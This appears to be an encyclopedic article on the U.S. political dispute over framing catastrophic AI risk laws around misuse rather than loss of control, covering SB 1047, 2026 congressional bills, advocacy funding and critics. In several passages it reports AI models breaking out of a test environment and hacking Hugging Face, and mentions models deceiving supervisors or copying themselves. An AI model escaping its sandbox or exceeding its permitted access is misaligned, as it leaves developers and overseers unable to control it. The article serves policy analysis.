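# Passing Catastrophic AI Risk Laws in the Name of Misuse: The Dispute over Legitimacy

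## What a misuse framing is and why it is disputed

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States have argued over laws to prevent rare but very large harms from the most capable AI systems. Some supporters fear that a terrorist or a hostile state will use AI to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Others fear that an AI system will act against the wishes of the company that built it and that nobody will be able to stop it. Many fear both. The dispute is about advocates who most fear losing control of AI but argue for the laws mainly by talking about terrorists and hackers. Critics say these advocates are hiding a contested agenda from voters. Defenders answer that people don't need to agree on why they want a rule if the rule is sound.

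Suppose an adviser urges a senator's staff to support a law that would make AI developers test their strongest models before releasing them. Her whole argument is about bioweapons. She says a model that knows enough virology could coach an amateur through steps that now take a trained team, and that developers won't discover this danger unless they test for it. She believes this argument, but the danger she fears most is an AI takeover. She leaves that out because she expects the staff would stop taking her seriously. This example is hypothetical, but the pattern it illustrates is probably real. In a 2023 online debate under a post by Leahy and Gabe, two critics within the AI safety movement, a commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant review described a similar habit. The commenter was giving an impression from those conversations, not a count.

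### The terms

*Misuse* means harm that people do using an AI system. *Loss of control* means harm that an AI system does by acting against the wishes of its developer and users, when they cannot reliably stop it. This split is standard. According to a summary by IISD, a policy research institute, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use as one group of risks and puts possible loss of control in another, malfunctions. The third group covers broader effects on society, such as disruption of the job market.

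An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often use the phrase to mean loss of control, but misuse could in principle be existential too, as with an engineered pandemic. A loss of control can also be fairly small. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks so that it could measure their hacking skill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The same skill that made the escape harmful would make such a model useful to a criminal, so misuse and loss of control are less separate in practice than by definition.

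A *catastrophic risk provision* is a legal clause aimed at rare, very large harms from *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

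A *misuse framing* is an argument for such a provision that rests mainly or only on the misuse it would prevent. The *framing gap* is the difference between the reasons advocates give for a law and the reasons that motivate them. The gap depends on the advocate's motives as well as the argument, so a biosecurity specialist who repeated the adviser's talk word for word, but had no particular view on takeover, would have no gap.

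The adviser can leave takeover out because much of what she wants would also guard against it. Developers can test a model before release both for its ability to help with weapons and for a tendency to deceive its supervisors, though these are different tests, and a law that required only one kind would serve only one purpose. Under a duty to report serious incidents, officials would learn of a user's attack and of a model's escape. Protecting the *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy, keeps out thieves who would remove the safeguards and also makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Other measures address only one of the two risks. A filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens does nothing about a model that acts without anyone asking. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under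 which a federal center would track how AI systems develop later AI systems on their own, and such a center would be hard to justify by citing bioweapons.

### Three complaints

Critics of misuse framing often make three complaints in one breath, and each needs different evidence.

One complaint is that the stated reason is false. On this view, AI models add little to what a determined person could learn from a library, so the adviser is frightening the senator with an unreal danger. Her motives don't matter to this complaint, because she could be sincere and still wrong. Whether the complaint is right depends on how much the models help attackers, which experiments and the record of actual attacks can at least partly settle.

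Another complaint grants that the bioweapon danger is real but objects that it isn't the adviser's main reason. Judging this complaint requires evidence about what advocates believe and how much each belief matters to them, which is much harder to get. One test is what she would do if someone convinced her that takeover was impossible. The bioweapon argument is a real but secondary reason if she would still go to the senator's office, and a *pretext* if she would stay home. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one and would not have led its speaker to act. Most people probably couldn't say with much confidence what they would do, and outsiders are even less able to tell.

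The remaining complaint is that the law does more than the stated reason requires. Judging this again doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, only the bill and the argument for it. A *stand-alone test* asks whether the stated reason would by itself justify the burdens the provision imposes. Testing models for weapons knowledge plausibly passes, if the danger is real. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from late 2026, is harder to justify this way. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let regulators limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and in effect ban fully automated AI research. One could argue that slower growth gives defenders time to prepare for misuse, but that is a stretch. The sponsors don't rely on that argument either. Representative Sara Jacobs complained openly of models that "break out of test environments" (Office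 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Google, Meta and OpenAI made a version of the overreach complaint against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts their objection that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms that come from using them. On this view, if bad users are the problem, the law should punish bad users. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio answered that when a developer releases a model for anyone to copy and modify, some of the harm could be irreversible, and terms of service that ban illegal activity won't prevent it. His argument doesn't assume an AI takeover, so misuse alone can justify duties on developers, though how many duties, and how burdensome, remains open.

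One complaint can apply without the other. If a law requires only better security for model weights, and thieves really are trying to steal them, then the adviser's stated reason fully supports the law and only the complaint about her motives remains. If a sincere biosecurity expert drafts a bill that covers ten times as many companies as the danger calls for, the bill is bad even though nobody has hidden anything.

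People also bring a complaint about hidden policy preferences into this dispute. Leahy and Gabe were angriest at people who privately wanted to halt all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, while publicly backing something milder. A reader of Leahy and Gabe on another forum compared this to wanting a $20 minimum wage and campaigning for $15, which is not dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresents her preference elsewhere. The comparison seems right for someone who asks for less than she wants, but the adviser may be asking for exactly the law she wants and keeping quiet about why.

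### From the 2023 hearings to the bills of 2026

In March 2023 Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, then discussed measures that would help either way, such as outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. Senators held more AI hearings that year, but the first big legislative fight was in California, over State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Kohler notes that Anthropic gave the bill measured support because of misuse risks, which it thought could become serious within one to three years. Both houses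 passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor built around published safety plans and incident reports. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature passed its own version. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop it. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have put much of the states' framework into federal law while blocking state rules on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

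The break-in at Hugging Face changed the tone of the debate. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models, and Lieu argued for it by saying that AI systems can go rogue. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public in September with fears of existential risk. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks."

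Senators were then debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. None had become law. Because loss of control was discussed so openly in 2026, a charge of concealment has to rest mostly on the earlier years.

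### Who disagrees, and about what

The people who press the charge have little else in common. Opponents of AI regulation suspect that advocates cite bioweapons to win support for a belief about doomsday that they couldn't win openly. Some suspect a commercial motive instead. Representative Thomas Massie complained that tech executives write the laws that regulate them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This is a charge of *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Critics who put present harms first, such as Representative Zoe Lofgren, objected that SB 1047 addressed hypothetical dangers when misinformation and discrimination were already here. Critics inside the AI safety movement share the fear of takeover and want advocates to say so openly.

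Advocates on the other side try to stay within the *Overton window*, the range of views a politician can voice without being dismissed as extreme. Many come from *effective altruism* (EA), a movement that uses reasoning and evidence to try to do the most good. EA supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work. Some of these advocates defend their silence as ordinary politics. Others could appeal to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it.

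Four questions divide these camps:

- What did advocates actually hide? A fear that someone has published under her own name is not a secret, and a bill may name loss of control in its text. A busy senator may have read neither.
- Does the misuse case stand by itself? If it does, the senator got a law worth having for the reason she heard. The answer depends on the evidence about weapons and cyberattacks, and on what each provision costs.
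- Does motive bear on legitimacy at all? Legislators vote on a text, and every large coalition contains people with mixed reasons. But a legislator might have weighed the same text differently had she known what its drafters expected it to lead to.
- Does the gap cost trust or votes? Advocates expected plain talk of takeover to lose them a hearing, and their critics expect discovery to lose them more. Polls and roll calls bear on this only loosely, since nobody has run the same campaign both ways.

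## The charge from opponents of AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation usually say that a small group is writing its private beliefs into law. After California lawmakers amended SB 1047 in August 2024, a critic complained in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill still served the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires." The critic added that these billionaires paid the salaries at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill.

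The strongest version of the charge consists of four claims. The first is that a small, well-funded network is turning its beliefs about human extinction, which most voters never endorsed, into law under the label of ordinary safety rules. The second is that bills their supporters call light-touch contain large provisions that hardly anyone debates. The third is that a regulator created for one danger will go on to police others. The fourth is that talk of safety protects the companies that already lead the industry. One can accept any of these claims and reject the rest, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

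### The network in Washington

Much of the evidence about the network comes from the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) found that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is close to effective altruism and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid for the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it had in effect created in 2022.

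Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was also funding the think tanks that advised lawmakers. Bordelon listed grants of $97 million to a Georgetown University center on emerging technology and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023 alone.

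He also found what looks like concealment. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he asked because the proposal wasn't final.

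That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. This is the best case anyone has made that the network shaped a legal text. In a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. But the official, Alstott, had made them in Senate testimony a month before Biden signed the order, so anyone who wanted to know what RAND was asking for could have found out.

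Bordelon documented the fellows' funding, jobs and access. The claim that they were bending legislation toward extinction risk, or toward the interests of AI companies, was an inference, which he mostly attributed to critics. He didn't identify a clause that any fellow had written at a funder's request. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told him the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or steer them to particular offices. Bordelon did find a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" but also promised ideological diversity. The senators' offices mostly replied that senators make their own decisions. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked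 on biosecurity and had little to do with AI.

Bordelon found several of the placements on Horizon's own website, so Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation for Fortune, went too far in writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, more carefully objected that paying for fellows through Horizon masked where they came from, and thought Congress should require full disclosure. He seems right, since a senator's staff might well want to know that the foundation funding a colleague's salary has strong views on the bill they are drafting.

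Effective altruists' fear of extinction was hardly a secret. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from the end of 2023, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration." But in the same article, the economist Robin Hanson complained that effective altruists were "ratcheting up the stakes to the max," and others were tired of hearing about the apocalypse. It's hard to accuse people of hiding a fear they talked about so often. Some of them may have been outspoken in public and discreet in a senator's office, like the adviser in the opening example, but Politico's reporting doesn't show that.

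The feature's one allegation about framing comes from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher. She said that while she was at a Johns Hopkins health security center, it stressed how issues "could be characterized as catastrophic" in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center answered that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant. If Connell is right, people exaggerated ordinary risks to get money, which is nearly the reverse of presenting an exotic fear as an ordinary one.

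Whether the network is "well-funded" depends on the comparison. Hanson called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favor, and in 2023 it probably was. The balance is different in lobbying. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that two nonprofits focused on extinction risk registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and each spent close to $100,000 in three months. By 2025 AI lobbying had reached a record $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Opponents of regulation cite a larger figure for the other side. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story about a Bull Moose Project report that put spending by "doomer" donors at $5.9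 billion. The quoted total doesn't show how much went to AI policy.

The claim that voters never endorsed these beliefs is true in the sense that nobody has won a national election on them. But by September 2026 they were no longer confined to a small network. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll doesn't show what voters thought in 2023, and people who see a risk don't necessarily want any particular law.

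### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

The Trump administration took up the charge in September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that regulations from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" would handicap the United States against its competitors. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

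Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month with a public warning about AI. A week later, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." The adviser also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, among the people who built the network, and called their ties to it "the Anthropic knot."

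Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, but Scribner notes that Time magazine had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But the memo, as Curi and Caputo describe it, mainly argues that the movement's members are strange. It lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly linking any of them to Amodei. A voter might reasonably dislike all of that and still want companies to test their models for weapons knowledge.

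The most detailed version of this charge from 2026 appeared in a Stanford student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Much of his case concerns an open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed in late July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through details such as an account on the movement's online forum, a talk at its 2016 conference, past employers and a political donation.

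Those details make it likely that some of the organizers belong to the same movement. They don't show premeditation, as a plan older than the break-in might, and they don't explain why 1,300 people signed. Wang's point about campaign money is better. He reported that Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Representative Ted Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Representative Jay Obernolte's. Both men introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure.

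But Lieu's record doesn't fit the story of a captured politician very well. According to Politico's feature, a director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with founders from the movement, cornered him at a film screening in November 2023 and urged him to restrict openly released models. He was noncommittal and said afterward that he wasn't sure the existential threats were real. He introduced his "kill switch" bill only after the break-in, which probably did more to change his mind than the network did, though both may have mattered. By then, support for oversight had also spread well beyond effective altruists. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was embracing AI oversight policies it had once rejected.

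### Large provisions and little debate

The best argument about neglected provisions comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 but is not hostile to the safety movement. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after Governor Newsom's veto, Ball called it "a sweeping bill," though its supporters often described it as "light touch." Besides new liability for developers, he wrote, it included an auditing industry with a regulator to oversee it, whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster, and a requirement that data centers identify their customers. He wrote that only liability got much public debate, and that the customer-identification rule, which banks know as "know your customer," would have been a major policy by itself but "barely warranted discussion."

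This is a fair criticism of how the bill moved through the legislature, but it's weaker evidence of a disguised agenda. The rule was in the published text, and it may be the easiest of the provisions Ball listed to justify by misuse alone, since a government worried about terrorists training a dangerous model would want to know who is renting the machines. A legislator who had heard only about bioweapons would have had no reason to feel tricked by it. Ball didn't allege a trick, and he proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces and debating each one. He also warned the movement against seeking revenge by allying with unions and other groups that dislike AI for their own reasons.

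Opponents also used up a good deal of the debate on things the bill didn't say. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) went through four of them:

- Critics said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this didn't mean certainty.
- Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. A perjury conviction in California requires a person to state something they know is false.
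- The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. An amendment had already limited the duty for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled.
- Several opponents said the bill would burden startups and academics. It covered only models above its training-cost threshold, or versions that someone had spent more than $10 million modifying.

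Brookings was less sure about Li's complaint than about the others, because another sentence in the amended bill still applied the shutdown duty to any covered model. Legislators later fixed the wording. Brookings also granted that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the perjury clause. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and the perjury penalty with a civil one, partly in response to objections that misread the bill. The customer-identification rule may have gotten little attention partly because people were arguing about whether programmers would go to jail. Even Brookings's long defense of the bill mentioned the rule only at the end of a list.

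### Regulators that outgrow their purpose

Conservatives who make this claim are mostly thinking about speech. Cruz argued in his 2024 letter that the Biden administration had censored social media "under the guise of protecting the public" and would now do the same through AI. Some of his evidence does show that officials and their advisers used the word "safety" for both weapons and false statements. He noted that Vice President Harris had discussed misinformation while speaking of AI's existential threats at an AI safety summit in 2023. He also quoted RAND researchers who suggested that the government set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms.

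Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extends the argument to people's careers. One of its examples is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested that Facebook could delay Donald Trump's posts by a week instead of banning him. Two years later, OpenAI put him on a committee for a grant program about public input into AI rules. An adviser to a company's grant program has no legal power over anyone's speech, though someone who fears censorship may well dislike the appointment.

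How far a regulator can stretch a law depends a lot on its wording. The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds would make it very hard to treat a false statement about an election as a catastrophe. Laws that refer loosely to "harms" offer much less protection. Ball notes that the legal category of "critical infrastructure" has expanded to include casinos and ballparks. He was criticizing laws that regulate particular uses of AI, where an official has to decide which uses are "high stakes" and tends to include nearly everything. His criticism is awkward for the companies that had wanted SB 1047 to target uses, since on Ball's account their approach is more likely to expand in scope.

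The Center for AI Safety advertised that the bill's new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, had been eliminated. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* replied that legislators had eliminated it "in name only." According to Brookings, a slimmer board replaced the division, with power to issue guidance and update the thresholds for which models the bill covered. The advertisement was therefore misleading, though the change was more than a new name. The board's power to update thresholds could also have been the start of a wider expansion. That risk doesn't depend on anyone's secret beliefs, because an agency whose founders cared only about bioweapons could expand just as easily.

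### Safety rules and the leading companies

Cruz also alleged a commercial motive. He wrote in 2024 that large AI companies were using advisers inside the Biden administration to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). People with very different politics agreed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wants more regulation of today's systems, told Bordelon that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies" because only a few companies could afford to comply.

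Open Philanthropy does have personal and financial ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with her brother. Levine answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies but not on their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity.

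That move removed his personal gain but left the philanthropy with an interest in AI companies doing well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that about $40 billion a year of Coefficient Giving's future money depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. But this incentive doesn't clearly favor regulation, because rules that kept out competitors would raise the value of the shares, while rules that slowed the leading companies would lower it.

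Levine's argument about costs is also incomplete. A law that exempts small developers can still make it harder for them to catch up, because its duties begin at about the size where they would start to compete. Some people may also want fewer companies for reasons other than money. Hanson told Politico that many effective altruists think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer." A rule they supported for that reason could entrench Anthropic as much as one Anthropic had paid for.

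The leading companies mostly haven't wanted safety rules, though one would expect them to if the rules worked in their favor. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In May 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Sacks helped talk Trump out of signing an order that would have had the government test advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic is the exception, and the charge fits it better than it fits the industry. A researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that the fight over campaign money "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

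In the fullest reply to the commercial charge, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also noted that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the industry. People have also given up money over these fears. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it.

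This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. It doesn't settle whether a given rule helps Anthropic, because a sincere person can support a rule that also makes him richer, and may find its flaws harder to see. It also doesn't answer the other accusation, because if Amodei has feared extinction since 2013, he is the kind of believer the critics of SB 1047 were complaining about.

Opponents often accuse supporters of AI laws of hiding both a belief that AI could cause extinction and a profit motive, but evidence for one tends to count against the other. To prove a hidden belief, a critic needs private messages or old writings that reveal a fear the speaker left out when asking for a law. To prove a hidden profit motive, the critic needs to show that a company pushed for a clause that favors it, preferably one at odds with its stated fears. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire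 bucks shaping AI policy*, that he had asked "a ton of people" whether the motive was belief or profit and didn't think the answer was either/or, though even critics considered most effective altruists "true believers."

One clause in SB 1047 fits the second test. At Anthropic's request, legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue a developer for careless safety practices before any harm was imminent. Brookings thought this made the bill significantly less protective. Anthropic may have had honest legal reasons. But if it acted out of self-interest, a safety-minded company weakened a safety law, whereas under the theory of regulatory capture it should have wanted a stricter one.

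## The charge from critics who put present harms first

Some of the people most impatient with talk of extinction want more AI regulation. They worry about software that turns down job applicants because of their race, or about fake nude pictures of real people. They complain that laws aimed at catastrophes take up attention and legislative time that people harmed today need more. They also question the legitimacy of how such laws are passed. In their view, voters are angry about AI because of harms they have already seen, and advocates use that anger to pass laws that do little for the victims.

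### The distraction argument

In December 2023 the Senate held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." One speaker, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, argued that senators should focus mostly on present harms. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) wrote that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms such as racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about social benefits and civil rights abuses in policing.

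Her main reason was the lack of evidence. Politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did to people, and she thought nobody had comparable evidence about AI. She also objected that predictions of an AI apocalypse cannot be proved or disproved. She did grant that doomsday was a risk that Congress should take into account.

Haven then argued that laws against present harms would also help with future ones. If developers had to test their systems and report the results, officials could spot discrimination now and new dangers later. She pointed out that researchers had learned about AI's ability to design poisons by testing for it. Her approach reverses that of the adviser in the opening example, who uses the threat of bioweapons to promote a law that also guards against takeover. Haven used a forum on doomsday to promote laws against discrimination, but she said openly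 which problem she put first. Her claim seems only partly right, because checking whether hiring software treats applicants fairly wouldn't reveal whether a frontier model can escape from a test environment.

Part of her statement is harder to defend since the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. She assigned a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure to "the realm of thought experiments." Hugging Face isn't a power grid, but the attack was of a similar kind.

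Other critics were still making the argument that September. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that debating whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) added that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

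Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, makes a satirical version of the charge in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). Greenwood imagines that the United States had ignored aviation engineers worried about drones hitting passenger jets and instead paid recent graduates to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke assumes that an AI takeover is about as likely as dogs with thumbs, which the other side disputes. Greenwood's complaint about who gets paid is more serious, since experts on ordinary harms could be losing their jobs to extinction researchers even if the extinction researchers were right. But Greenwood partly blames those losses on President Trump's attacks on nonprofits and universities, which the safety movement didn't cause.

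Not everyone on the left agrees. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman compares liberals who dismiss the threat from AI to conservatives who denied climate change.

### SB 1047 and the harms it left out

The distraction argument had its biggest test in California, in the debate over SB 1047. On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

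Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill dealt with "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and that "Terminator" risks were not its focus. On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Governor Newsom. They now called the bill skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios" as well as existential risks, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

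The misuse framing didn't satisfy these critics because, to someone who thinks first about people AI has already harmed, an AI-designed pandemic is nearly as hypothetical as an AI takeover. Advocates who talk about bioweapons to sound more practical may win some support from national security officials, but probably much less from Lofgren. Her complaint also doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything, since she could have believed all of Wiener's reply and still thought the bill had the wrong priorities.

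Supporters of the bill mostly conceded that it left these harms out. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored it, agreed that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes and misinformation. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he called for a "both/and" approach and said his group was working on those problems separately. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't deal with floods.

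Lessig is right if the legislature can pass both bills, but if it has time for only one, a supporter of the flood bill has good reason to be upset.

People can also profess concern for victims just to defeat a law. A legislator could mention deepfake victims, help defeat a safety bill and then do nothing about deepfakes. There's no good evidence that Lofgren was doing this, although most of her letter was about other matters, including missing technical standards, open-source software and California's economy, and Gandhi accused the House members of echoing the industry's arguments. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections, and after the veto she repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data," according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

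### Experiments on attention

Researchers can partly test whether talk of extinction distracts the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

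Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (February 2024, 3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (May 2024, 1,500 people each in the U.S. and UK) | Study 3 (June 2024, 4,800 Americans) |
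|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | — | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about anything else. In Study 3, every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

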